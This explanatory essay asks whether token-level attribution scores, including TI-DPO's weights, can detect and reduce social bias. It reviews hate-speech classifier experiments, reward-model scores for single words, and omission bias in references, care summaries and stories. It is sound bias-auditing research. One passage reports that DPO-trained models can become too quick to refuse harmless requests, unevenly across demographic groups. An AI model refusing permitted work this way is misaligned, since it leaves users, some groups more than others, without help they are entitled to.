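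### What explanations are supposed to add

Two models might shortlist the same surgeons, one because of their surgical records and the other because of their names. Comparing the shortlists would not reveal the difference, but a good explanation of each model's choices might. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles that made arguments of this kind and sorted the arguments into seven claims. The claim about TI-DPO combines three of these, namely that explanations help people report unfairness, find its sources and reduce it.

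Deck and colleagues object that low importance for sensitive features is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal treatment of groups. Suppose the hospital's model shortlists anyone whose reference includes "brilliant" and ignores pronouns. If referees use that word for 60% of the men and 40% of equally good women, the model produces a 20-point gap in shortlisting rates even though "he" and "she" both score zero. The hospital could close the gap by giving women's references a bonus, but then "she" would affect the model's output and get a high score. An auditor who looked only at pronoun scores would approve the biased model and flag the corrected one.

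Using group information can also be legitimate. The language of hate speech varies with its target, so a classifier that has to ignore the target may become worse at protecting some groups.

Balkır and colleagues raise more practical doubts. Most methods explain one prediction at a time, so the auditor has to choose which texts to examine, and therefore which biases to look for. It is also hard to tell how far a problem in one text extends to others. People may also fail to recognize a bias when they see it. If the scores highlight a slur that members of a group have reclaimed, a reader who doesn't know this will probably think the classifier is right.

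Balkır and colleagues searched the main archive of language technology papers and found only a handful that used explanations to uncover social bias. All but one of these applied the explanations to a few examples as a demonstration. The three shaded responses in the TI-DPO paper are similar evidence.

### A large test on hate speech

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They used models that classify online comments as toxic or not, with comments from two public datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. Each comment mentioned a race (black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They removed comments with slurs or insulting references to a group, because such words are a reasonable basis for calling a comment toxic.

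They trained BERT and its close relative RoBERTa to classify the comments, and asked three generative models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to answer yes or no. They also tested versions of these models that they had tried to debias, for example by balancing the training data or instructing the model not to rely on stereotypes.

Their measure of bias in a single prediction is a counterfactual test. For a comment $x$ about group $g$, they replace the group's words with those of each other group $h$ and calculate the individual unfairness, which can be written as

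$$U(x)=\left|\,p(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{h\neq g}p(x_{g\to h})\right|$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the answer that the model gave to the original comment, $k$ is the number of other groups, and $x_{g\to h}$ is the comment after the swap. Suppose a model calls a comment about Muslims toxic with 80% probability, and gives the same answer with 70% for Christians and 74% for Jews. The average of the last two is 72%, so the unfairness is 8 points. (Opposite changes cancel in this formula. If the two other probabilities were 70% and 90%, the unfairness would be zero. This can't happen with race or gender, where the study has only two groups.)

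The researchers then applied 16 variants of 11 attribution methods. For each comment, they looked only at the scores of words on a prepared list of group terms and kept the score with the largest absolute value. If a method works, this score should be higher for comments with higher unfairness. They calculated the correlation between the score and unfairness separately for each group and each answer, then averaged the absolute values of the correlations.

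### Finding biased predictions within one model

The table shows results for comments about race in Civil Comments. The last column shows how the explanations for BERT score on comprehensiveness, one of the faithfulness measures described earlier. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Correlation with unfairness, BERT | Correlation with unfairness, Qwen3-4B | Comprehensiveness, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
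| Occlusion (hide a word, record the change), sign removed | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.2 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.5 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.8 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.49 | 0.32 | 4.9 |
| DecompX (follows each token's contribution through the layers) | 0.40 | not tested | 16.1 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 | 7.4 |
| KernelSHAP (an approximation of SHAP) | 0.21 | 0.02 | 6.0 |
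| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.8 |

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares. Like TI-DPO's L1 norm, it measures the size of a gradient and ignores its direction. This kind of score did well on BERT and best of all on Qwen3-4B, the generative model. Scores made by averaging the same gradients were nearly useless, presumably because positive and negative numbers cancel. This result agrees with what Bastings and colleagues found with planted words.

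Wang and colleagues also used the gradient score as a simple filter. They took 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B and flagged the half with the highest scores on race words. The flagged predictions had an average unfairness of 5.02 points, compared with 0.09 for the rest. An auditor who checked only the 2,000 flagged comments would have covered about 98% of the total unfairness.

The scores are less helpful within the flagged half. The correlation between being flagged and unfairness was only 0.194, even though the averages are far apart. This can happen if unfairness is concentrated in relatively few predictions and most of the flagged ones are only slightly unfair. Using the full scores raises the correlation to 0.32, which accounts for about 10% of the variation in unfairness.

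Part of the success may also come from the model's uncertainty rather than anything specific to race words. Suppose that swapping a group word shifts a classifier's internal score by 0.5 in two different comments. If the model was undecided about the first comment, its probability moves from 50% to 62%. If it was 99.3% sure about the second, its probability moves only to 99.6%. The gradient of the probability is also almost forty times smaller for every word in the second comment. So if the researchers took gradients of the probability, as their notation suggests, both the attribution scores and the unfairness would be high wherever the model was unsure.

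*ConfPO* (2025) reports a related pattern in preference training, where tokens the model has little confidence in tend to have large gradients, though these are gradients with respect to the model's parameters, not the embeddings. To find out how much the race words contribute, one could compare the gradient filter with a list of the predictions the model was least sure of. Wang and colleagues do not report this comparison. They mention that raw scores worked better than normalized ones, as one would expect if a comment's overall sensitivity explains part of the result.

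This may not matter much for a filter, since the flagged predictions are the ones that change when the group changes. But it matters for the claim that a high score identifies the responsible word, because when a comment gets an uncertain prediction, its commas may have unusually large gradients too.

### Model judges, faithfulness and human readers

The researchers also had a language model, Qwen3-4B, classify the comments and then indicate whether stereotypes had influenced its answer. It flagged 86 of the 4,000 predictions, and these had an average unfairness of only 0.065, compared with 2.59 for the others. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, did better when given the same predictions to check. It flagged 399, with an average unfairness of 4.42, compared with 2.35 for the others.

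In another version, the judge named the five words that most influenced the answer, and the researchers checked whether a race word was among them. For Qwen3-4B, the averages were 3.55 when a race word was among the five and 1.49 when none was. For GPT-OSS-120B, they were 3.33 and 1.65. The gradient filter did better than all of these.

Both judges are weak compared with the best models of late 2026, so a stronger judge might do better. The judges also had to report what caused an earlier answer, which a model may not be able to do. Their task would have been easier if they had seen both versions of a comment and the two probabilities, but then a judge would hardly be necessary.

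The faithfulness scores in the table are only weakly related to how well a method finds bias. DecompX had the most faithful explanations on BERT, but its scores correlated only moderately with unfairness. Removing the sign from the occlusion scores greatly reduced their comprehensiveness but slightly improved the correlation. Wang and colleagues explain that faithfulness measures test the scores of all the words by masking them, while their bias measure replaces only the group words. An auditor therefore can't choose a method by its published faithfulness and has to test it on known cases of the bias in question.

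Training can also make a model's explanations look unbiased while the model remains biased. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT to rely less on race words, occlusion and most L2-based scores still detected the remaining bias, but attention became much less reliable.

The automatic filter checked only words specified in advance. Yang and colleagues presumably expect a person to read the weights, and an appendix to the hate speech study comes closer to testing this. Six annotators looked at explanations for 48 predictions about race, half from BERT and half from Qwen3-4B. They rated from 1 to 5 how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias or stereotypes. Their ratings correlated with the measured unfairness at 0.43 for occlusion without signs, 0.40 for attention and 0.34 for ordinary occlusion.

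For gradient times input with the L2 norm, the method in this experiment most similar to TI-DPO's score, the correlation was only 0.12. The annotators nevertheless found it the easiest of the six methods to interpret. As an automatic detector, the same score had been among the better methods on BERT and among the best on Qwen3-4B. The ranking of the methods is uncertain with only 48 examples, but it suggests that a score that works in a program may not work for a reader. The annotators also never rated bias without an explanation, so we don't know how much of their success came from reading the comments alone.

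### Choosing the fairer model

Developers often want to know which of several models is least biased, for example before and after adding new preference data. One possible method is to compare the models' average scores on group words. Wang and colleagues tried this with seven versions of each classifier and four of each generative model. They calculated the average score on up to 500 validation comments and checked whether it predicted the models' unfairness on separate test comments.

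Some methods ranked the models well for one kind of bias, but none did so consistently. Measuring unfairness directly on the validation comments worked better. It ranked the four versions of Qwen3-4B perfectly, though a random ranking would do so one time in 24. The researchers suggest that debiasing changes how a model distributes its attribution scores, so that scores from different versions are no longer comparable. Scores from the same version could still be compared with each other.

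Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) had already found something similar in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*. They trained text classifiers with various methods for reducing bias or for making explanations more plausible to people, and concluded that fairness and explainability were "orthogonal", so progress on one did not imply progress on the other.

Wang and colleagues found that neither the attribution scores nor the group disparities measured on the validation comments predicted the disparities on the test comments better than chance. An auditor should therefore be careful with a difference in error rates based on a few hundred texts, since it may well reverse in another sample.

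Given these results, it's unclear why anyone would use attribution scores when they can swap the group words instead. For race or gender, measuring individual unfairness by swapping takes one extra run of the model per comment. Occlusion took 4.2 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B, and even the much faster gradient method took 0.24 seconds. Attribution is more attractive where a swap produces nonsense, as in a comment about the history of a particular religion. But the study used swaps to measure unfairness, so it can't show how well the scores work in those cases.

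### Reducing bias with the scores

The most encouraging result for TI-DPO's promise of mitigation comes from using the scores during training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the classifier's ordinary loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{debias}}$$

$L_{\text{debias}}$ is the average absolute attribution score on the listed group words, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty trains the model to rely less on those words when classifying comments. The researchers tried several values of $\alpha$ and kept the one with the best balance between accuracy and fairness on validation data.

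The penalty most consistently reduced the gap in false negatives, the difference between groups in how often the model misses a toxic comment. With Integrated Gradients on BERT, this gap between comments about black and white people fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell only from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the gap in accuracy between the two groups rose from 1.6 to 3.3 points, even in the version chosen to keep that gap small. Other attribution methods also reduced only some disparities. So the scores can help reduce bias, but someone has to decide which disparity matters most and check that the others haven't become worse.

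Combining the penalty with older methods seemed to work even better. Training BERT on comments with swapped group words reduced its average unfairness on race to 0.55 points, and adding a penalty based on gradient times input reduced it further, to 0.001. But low unfairness alone does not show that a model works well, because a model that gave every comment the same probability of being toxic would have an unfairness of zero. Wang and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the combined models.

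TI-DPO's weights increase the training pressure on high-scoring tokens, whereas the penalty reduces the model's reliance on words that somebody has listed. A developer could add such a penalty to preference training, but it would work just as well with ordinary DPO as with TI-DPO.

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) illustrates why one has to measure the result of an intervention. Alam examined a method that scores attention heads, the components through which a language model passes information between tokens. The method looks for heads that are active in biased answers and switches them off. Alam asked two models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and counted an answer as unfair if it chose a group and fair if it declined or hedged.

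In short answers, this label matched whether the answer mentioned a group in 59 of 60 cases, so it was impossible to tell whether the heads responded to unfairness or just to words like "women". None of the sets of heads that Alam switched off reduced the rate of unfair answers. One set appeared to lower it by 12.7 points, but 31% of the model's output had become unclassifiable.

The hate speech study avoids this confusion because every comment mentions a group, and the researchers compare comments with higher and lower measured unfairness. An auditor who scans preference data for heavily weighted pronouns could still be misled, since "he" may have a high weight simply because pronouns help a model predict the next words.

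### Which conditions hold in preference training?

The hate speech study is the best evidence for the claim about TI-DPO. It shows that gradient size, a seemingly crude measure, can detect social bias in modern generative models without any planted words. Wang and colleagues also found similar results in a smaller test on tweet sentiment and in models trained in different ways. How much this helps TI-DPO depends on whether its weights work under the same conditions.

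TI-DPO does not meet the most important condition, which is that the scores explain the decision being audited. Its gradient explains a next-token prediction, not the preference, whereas Wang and colleagues explained the answer they were auditing, "toxic" or "not toxic". A developer could instead explain the model's choice of "he" over "she", but would have to calculate this separately from training.

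The prepared list of words is easier to provide. An auditor can search preference data for pronouns, names and religions, and the list may not have to be complete. In one test, Wang and colleagues used only five pronouns to calculate the scores but 222 words per gender to measure unfairness, and detection worked almost as well. But the auditor still has to suspect gender bias first. Yang and colleagues claim that their weights make the source of a bias explicit without anyone naming it beforehand.

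The study doesn't test that stronger claim, because it compares the score for "black" in one comment with the score for "black" in another, not with the scores for other words in the same comment. A method could do perfectly on this comparison even if "black" ranked tenth in every comment, behind punctuation and verbs. TI-DPO's weights are better suited to comparing words within a response, because they add up to one before the bell curve is applied. But this normalization discards differences in overall sensitivity between responses, which may have helped make the raw scores useful.

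In the hate speech study, the group words were in text that somebody else had written and the model classified. TI-DPO feeds the finished response back into the model, so a pronoun in the response is technically part of the input too. But a model with a stereotype about surgeons generates the "he" itself, and an audit should find out what led it to do so.

The study also had a clear standard for what counts as unfair, because whether a comment is toxic should rarely depend on which group it mentions. In preference data, however, changing a pronoun often introduces a real error, because the prompt has already given the person's gender. An auditor would have to keep only the pairs in which the prompt doesn't specify the person's gender.

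Finally, the researchers left out models that reason step by step before answering, because attribution falls mostly on the reasoning rather than the original text. This excludes many models in use today.

The same experiment would be fairly easy to run on TI-DPO. One could take a trained model and a few thousand responses about people whose gender the prompt does not specify, record the weight of each pronoun, then swap the pronouns and measure how much the total implicit reward of each response changes. If the weights predicted these changes better than the position of the pronoun or the model's uncertainty did, they would help in choosing which preference pairs to read first.

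## Can a reward model's scores for single words reveal bias?

An auditor can get a reward model's score for a single word without an attribution method, by submitting the word as a complete answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with every token in the vocabularies of ten reward models. In some of the models, names of minority groups were among the lowest-scoring answers, although the researchers had not given the search a list of groups. This is stronger evidence of learned bias than a training weight, but it doesn't show whether the bias came from the preference data or from the pretrained model the reward model was built on.

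### Every token as an answer

The ten models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and nine of them were in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. Their developers had built them from two families of language models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The Gemma-based models scored about 256,000 tokens each and the Llama-based ones about 128,000, including word fragments and bits of programming code. The researchers then sorted the tokens by score.

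When a Llama-based reward model with 3 billion parameters scored single tokens as answers to what the greatest thing ever is, "freedom" scored highest, at 3.36. "Homosexuals" scored −11.31, and only one token, a piece of code, scored lower. "Raping" scored −10.68. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap of 0.63 implies a 65% chance that an annotator would choose "raping" over "homosexuals".

A Gemma-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, put "LOVE" first. Near the bottom, "blacks" appeared among slurs, "Hitler" and words for rape and murder. (So did "pathologist", so not every low score has an obvious meaning.)

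Most of the ten models had no ordinary name for a minority group among their twenty lowest-scoring tokens. Several instead had words for prejudice, such as "racism" and "homophobic", and one had both "Democrats" and "Republicans". An auditor who has checked one reward model therefore can't assume much about another, even if both do well on the same leaderboard.

### Why this is better evidence than a training weight

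A reward score can count for or against a word, whereas TI-DPO's weight for "he" can't be negative. The reward score also comes from a model that developers trained to predict preferences, while TI-DPO's weight comes from a next-token prediction that has little to do with them. The auditor gets the reward score by changing the answer and measuring the result, so they don't have to rely on an explanation that might be unfaithful.

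One-word answers also avoid the problem of dividing credit, because a single token gets the whole reward.

The search can also find a bias that nobody suspected, and the inability to do this was the main weakness of attribution scores. But it works only for biases large enough to push a word to one end of the ranking. In the surgeon example, annotators gave male surgeons a bonus of 0.4. The scores of the Gemma-based model above had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a shift of 0.4 would leave "he" in the middle of the list, where nobody would notice it.

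Comparisons are safest between answers to the same prompt, because the prompt alone can change the score. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a reward model to score the same responses under prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. The model gave the higher score when the person was white in 69.0% of race comparisons and when the person was male in 73.8% of gender comparisons, with average differences of about 0.24.

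The 0.24 difference may not be evidence of bias, because a constant added to every score for one prompt cancels out in Bradley-Terry training. Demir and colleagues also found that responses scored higher under the version of the prompt for which a language model had written them, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. Reinforcement learning with this reward model would therefore encourage different answers for different groups.

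### What else affects the score

A low score for a group's name may depend more on the question than on the group. Christian and colleagues also asked for the best and the worst thing ever, and many tokens scored badly on both. When they added the two scores for the small Gemma-based model, 14 of the 20 lowest tokens named a social group, and "Jews" had the lowest total.

They call this linguistic erasure, meaning that the model avoids mentioning certain groups at all. But most people would want "Jews" to score low as an answer to what the worst thing ever is, and no group's name is a sensible answer to either question. The 14 words also included "Whites" and "Germans". To show a bias against one group, an auditor would have to compare its name with other groups' names under the same prompt.

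The wording of the question also affects how finely a model distinguishes between words. With "greatest", eight of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. With "worst", the pattern reversed on average, although only half the models showed the reversal. Differences between low-scoring group names may therefore be hard to see when the question is positive.

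More common words also scored significantly higher in all ten models for "best", in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative the words were, the effect was significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The name of a small group could therefore score low partly because people seldom write it, so an auditor should compare names that are about equally common.

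Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. The data covered 7,530 items and 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with one another. Humans ranked "Black people" about 203rd, but its average rank across the models was 6,591.

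This difference is striking, but "Human sexual activity" also fell, from 45th to 5,913th, so the models may give low scores to anything that often appears in offensive text. The website's users were also not a representative sample, and they saw pictures with the items. The ranks of other ethnic groups would be a better comparison.

### From single words to sentences

People rarely want one-word answers, and annotators seldom judge them. A reward model that scores "homosexuals" as a complete answer has to extrapolate from longer responses and may do so badly.

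Christian and colleagues could not score every longer answer, so they used a search algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. Many of the single-token patterns recurred. Strings of code scored low for both positive and negative questions, and "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring short sequences for both. But the researchers ran only a few searches and did not formally test whether their main findings hold for longer answers.

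Studies with whole sentences give more mixed results. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models, five of them in detail. In one test, the models scored stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations of the same text. The leading models favoured the anti-stereotypical version for race and religion, but the stereotypical one for gender and profession. These opposite tendencies could cancel out, giving a strongly biased model an overall score near zero.

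Of the five models, the one with the least bias on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another. Across 24 models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) but, if anything, with less avoidance of gender stereotypes (−0.37).

Training against hostile text could produce both the results for race and the low scores for words like "blacks", though the two may seem to conflict. A model that learns to penalize racist statements may give higher scores to sentences that contradict a stereotype, and also penalize a group's name when it appears without context. An auditor who saw only the single-word scores might wrongly expect the model to reward racist sentences.

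*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models' scores for answers to opinion surveys with the answers that different groups of Americans had given. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best (average rank correlation of 0.67). These included people from the South and people with less formal education. The stereotypes differed from model to model, as with single words.

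### Preference data or pretraining?

Christian and colleagues suggest that the low scores for group names may be an unintended result of harmlessness training, in which annotators reject offensive responses. If the rejected responses often mention minorities, a reward model could learn to penalize the groups' names as well as the insults. They offer this only as a possibility, because developers document their training data poorly.

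Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, found some support for this in a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in prompts from the harmlessness part, while "old" and "American" appeared more often in those from the helpfulness part. The researchers also trained language models on the dataset with DPO and report that this can make models too quick to refuse harmless requests, more so for some demographic groups than for others.

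But these results concern words in prompts, and both responses in a pair share the same prompt. For a reward model to learn a penalty for "Muslims" as an answer, the word would probably have to appear more often in rejected responses than in chosen ones. That could easily happen if the chosen response is a brief refusal and the rejected one goes along with an insulting request, but checking would require counting how often the word appears in each.

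The bias could also come from the pretrained model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the same ten reward models again with 54 versions of the question. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "freedom", or with communion, such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The effect was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma language models gave these words before reward-model training.

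The ten reward models also differed in their training, so this comparison could not isolate the cause. The researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap, and roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed it.

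Models that started from Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from the others even after training on about 100,000 pairs. Another team trained Llama- and Gemma-based models on more than 630,000 pairs and still found a large gap between them, though its method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

This is good evidence that reward models inherit some values from pretraining. But Christian and colleagues tested words that name values, not names of social groups, so the low score for "homosexuals" could still have come from the preference data.

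Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion when they tested social groups in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They put "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of identical responses and recorded which version a reward model scored higher, then did the same with "I am black." and similar sentences. One reward model, trained on answers from a legal advice forum, scored the "woman" version higher about 90% of the time.

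Seven language models had different leanings before they were trained as reward models on data from Reddit and Anthropic. For example, one strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", and another preferred "hispanic" to "white". After training on the Reddit data, the models generally preferred "woman" to "man" and "black" to the other racial labels. After training on Anthropic's data, they preferred responses that didn't mention a gender to those that did, and they tended to prefer "white" to "black".

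When different starting models end up with similar biases, and those biases change with the dataset, they probably come from the data. The comparison between models before and after training is less certain, because Kumar and colleagues measured the untrained models differently, by asking them which response was better and comparing the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2".

Both findings could be right. Kumar and colleagues tested responses that were just like the training data apart from the added sentence, so the models could apply what they had learned from that data. One-word answers are so unlike the training data that a reward model may rely on associations from pretraining instead. If so, scoring single words is a rather poor way to find out what a model has learned from a preference dataset.

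A third source may be the stage before preference training, when developers usually train a language model to imitate good answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that this stage largely set the models' stances on topics such as abortion, and that training on two popular preference datasets afterwards changed those stances very little. This evidence comes from language models, not reward models, but it means that a model's stances can change between the end of pretraining and the start of preference training.

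### A comparison that would separate them

To find the source of a bias against a named group, one could train reward models from several base models on several preference datasets, with identical settings and every combination covered. The auditor would then score the names of two groups under many prompts and count how often the first group's name wins. Counting wins avoids comparing raw scores across models, which Ghazaryan and Dönmez warn against because each model has its own scale. Here is an invented result:

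| Base model | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 20% | 45% |
| Gemma | 30% | 55% |

Changing the dataset raises the share by 25 points with either base model, and changing the base model raises it by 10 points with either dataset. Most of the variation in this example would therefore come from the preference data. These comparisons would not reveal a bias shared by both base models or both datasets, so the auditor should also train on reversed labels. This should reverse a bias learned from the labels but not one inherited from the base model.

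Kumar and colleagues come closest to this design for social groups, but they did not test the groups' names as answers. Christian and colleagues tested single words and varied both factors, but they did not test group names. Combining the two approaches would take fairly little compute, since the reward models in the 2026 study had only 2 or 3 billion parameters. Even a clear result would show only which dataset was responsible, and finding the particular preference pairs would take other methods.

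### The same search after DPO

DPO doesn't produce a separate reward model, but an auditor could calculate the implicit token reward of every one-word answer. Christian and colleagues tested a closely related measure, the log ratio between a trained model and the original. To instill a known value, they trained a small Gemma model to answer the "greatest thing" question with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". Then they checked whether the log ratio ranked those ten words highest.

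The plain log ratio did not recover all ten, because it can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write. If training raises a token's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the log ratio is 6.9. If it raises another from 10% to 40%, the log ratio is only 1.4, although this is the change that users would notice. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

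$$\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability before training and $q$ is its probability after training. The second token now scores 0.35 and the first scores almost zero. This version recovered all ten planted words.

That is a success for a score based on log ratios, although the researchers planted the words through supervised training on example answers, not with preference labels. The correction also has a serious drawback for a bias audit. Hardly any model would answer "homosexuals" to the question about the greatest thing ever, before or after training, so the weighted score would be close to zero no matter how strongly the preference data had taught the model to avoid the word.

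## What if the bias lies in omission, framing or dialect?

The scores discussed so far apply to words in a response. But a model can also disadvantage a group by leaving something out, giving the same facts in a different tone, or reacting to someone's dialect. In these cases there is often no biased word to flag, and the bias shows only when someone compares how the model treats different groups.

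### A missing sentence

Suppose a hospital asks a model for reference letters for two surgeons whose CVs are identical and list twelve published papers:

- "Dr. Mark Lee is an excellent surgeon. Twelve published papers show his skill in research. Patients trust him."
- "Dr. Anna Lee is an excellent surgeon. Patients trust her."

Neither letter would seem worrying on its own, and everything in Anna's is favourable. But a hiring committee that received both would probably think Mark was the stronger candidate. Scoring the importance of each word in Anna's letter can't reveal the problem, because the letter doesn't mention her papers.

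Preference training could cause this difference even if no annotator penalizes a woman. Suppose the model initially mentions research in 60% of letters about men and 60% of letters about women. In letters about men, the research sentence has a reward of 1.0 for annotators, so 73% of the time they choose a letter with it over an otherwise identical letter without it. In letters about women, the sentence doesn't affect their choice. With β = 1 and perfect training, the model ends up mentioning research in 80% of letters about men and still in 60% of letters about women.

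The model makes this choice after the first sentence, when it writes either "Twelve" or "Patients". These two words have the following implicit token rewards:

| Next word | Letter about Mark | Letter about Anna |
|---|---|---|
| "Twelve" (mentions research) | 0.29 | 0 |
| "Patients" (skips it) | −0.71 | 0 |
| Difference | 1.00 | 0 |

Every score in the women's letters is zero, even though the bias disadvantages women. Some scores in the men's letters stand out, but a positive score for "research" in a surgeon's reference looks reasonable. An auditor can find the bias only by comparing the men's scores with the women's.

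As the −0.71 shows, an omission can affect the score of the word that the model writes instead. If annotators had disliked research in letters about women, "Patients" would have a positive score in Anna's letter. But hardly anyone who saw "Patients" highlighted would conclude that the letter lacked a publication record.

### What the rejected response can show

A defender of token scores could point out that the rejected response in a preference pair may contain what the chosen one lacks. Suppose annotators mark women down for research by 0.4, so that they prefer the version of Anna's letter without the papers 60% of the time. "Twelve published papers" then usually appears in the rejected letter, where "Twelve" has an implicit token reward of −0.18 after training. An auditor who reads signed scores for both responses can see that training has discouraged mentioning research in a woman's reference,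 which the chosen letter alone would not show.

This works only if one of the two responses includes the missing content. In the standard procedure, the same model writes both, so both may leave it out. Suppose a model mentions research in 80% of letters about men and 30% of letters about women, and writes the two letters in each pair independently. Both letters would omit research in 4% of the pairs about men and 49% of the pairs about women. If the model mentioned research in only 5% of letters about women, both letters would omit it in 90% of the pairs about women. So beyond a certain point, the more consistently a model leaves something out, the fewer pairs can reveal the omission.

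The negative score is also ambiguous, since annotators might like short letters. To rule this out, the auditor has to check whether the same sentence scores as badly in letters about men.

### Putting the missing sentence back

The auditor can also insert the missing sentence and score the letter again. For a group $g$, let $r(x_g,y_g)$ be the total reward of a letter, either from a reward model or from DPO's log ratios, and let $y_g+s$ be the same letter with the sentence $s$ inserted. The sentence is then worth

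$$\Delta_g=r(x_g,\,y_g+s)-r(x_g,\,y_g)$$

and the bias is $\Delta_{\text{men}}-\Delta_{\text{women}}$. In the first example this is 1.00 − 0 = 1.00, exactly the difference in what annotators rewarded.

This counterfactual test, which varies the content as well as the group, is much better than looking for suspicious tokens. It works even if no letter about a woman in the dataset mentions research, although the model may then have to extrapolate. Because each $\Delta_g$ compares two complete responses, the test doesn't require dividing credit among tokens, but that also means token scores contribute nothing to it.

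The auditor still has to know what to insert. If the prompt contains a CV or a medical record, the auditor can try facts from it, but a request for a short story provides no such list.

### Care records for men and women

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested a task where such a list exists. Rickman took 617 descriptions of older people's care needs, written by social workers in London, and made a copy of each with the person's gender swapped. Two models from 2024, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, and two older models then summarized both versions at six lengths. Since both versions of a record contained the same facts, systematic differences between the summaries had to come from the models.

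Gemma used 15,065 words about physical health in its summaries for men and 14,391 in those for women. For mental health, the counts were 3,623 and 3,351. Both differences were statistically significant, but the physical health difference is about one extra word in every five or six summaries, too small to notice by reading a few of them. Llama 3 showed no significant differences on any measure.

Most of the difference comes from Gemma leaving out women's illnesses rather than inventing illnesses for men. Rickman searched the records and summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, where a summary contained a diagnosis that the record did not. In one pair, the man's summary lists "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentions "subsequent health complications". An attribution method could give "complications" a high score, but readers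 would see nothing wrong with the word unless they knew what it had replaced.

Looking for negative words would have been misleading here. Two automatic measures of sentiment rated Gemma's summaries of women as slightly more positive than those of men, which could be mistaken for a bias against men. Rickman worries instead about bias against women, because local authorities allocate care according to need and a woman whose problems sound milder may get less of it. The study did not test actual care decisions, nor whether Gemma had learned the difference from preference data or earlier in training.

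### Characters who never appear

Even the comparison is harder to set up in open-ended writing. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) had five leading language models of 2023 write 500,000 short stories about school, work and relationships. The prompts asked for "American" characters but did not specify race or gender. They estimated each character's race from the first name, then divided each group's share of the characters by its share of the US population. A group that made up 10% of the population but only 5% of the characters would have a ratio of 0.5.

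In stories that did not call for one character to have power over another, the median ratio for White characters was between 1.25 and 1.34, depending on the setting. The medians for other racial groups ranged from 0.22 to 0.66, with the lowest for characters with Middle Eastern or North African names in workplace stories. First names are a rough guide to race, but the pattern was similar for gender, where the researchers identified non-binary characters mainly by pronouns. Non-binary characters appeared about a tenth as often as non-binary people do in the population.

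Some omissions are visible only across a whole collection of responses. If thousands of stories include no doctor called Ahmed, each story about a doctor called John is still unobjectionable, and no word in it is responsible for the omission. Measuring this kind of bias requires choosing a standard to compare the collection against, such as the census.

Minority names appeared much more often when the prompt called for a stronger and a weaker character, but mostly in the weaker role. In the conference version of the study, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2025) report that Claude made "Juan" a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once. In the workplace stories, "Priya" was the subordinate character 490 times and never the dominant one. One story calls her grateful and a valuable asset to her company. Shieh and colleagues object less to such compliments than to the fact that none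 of her portrayals include leadership qualities, which a reader can only discover by reading many stories.

Newer models still have this problem. *StereoTales* (2026) also extracted associations between groups and traits from open-ended stories. Each model produced about 200 benign associations and 20 to 45 harmful ones, and Gemini 3 Flash produced the highest number of harmful ones. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Many of the harmful associations were the same across models, which the paper attributes to shared pretraining data and similar alignment methods, so preference data is only one possible source.

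### Unequal refusals

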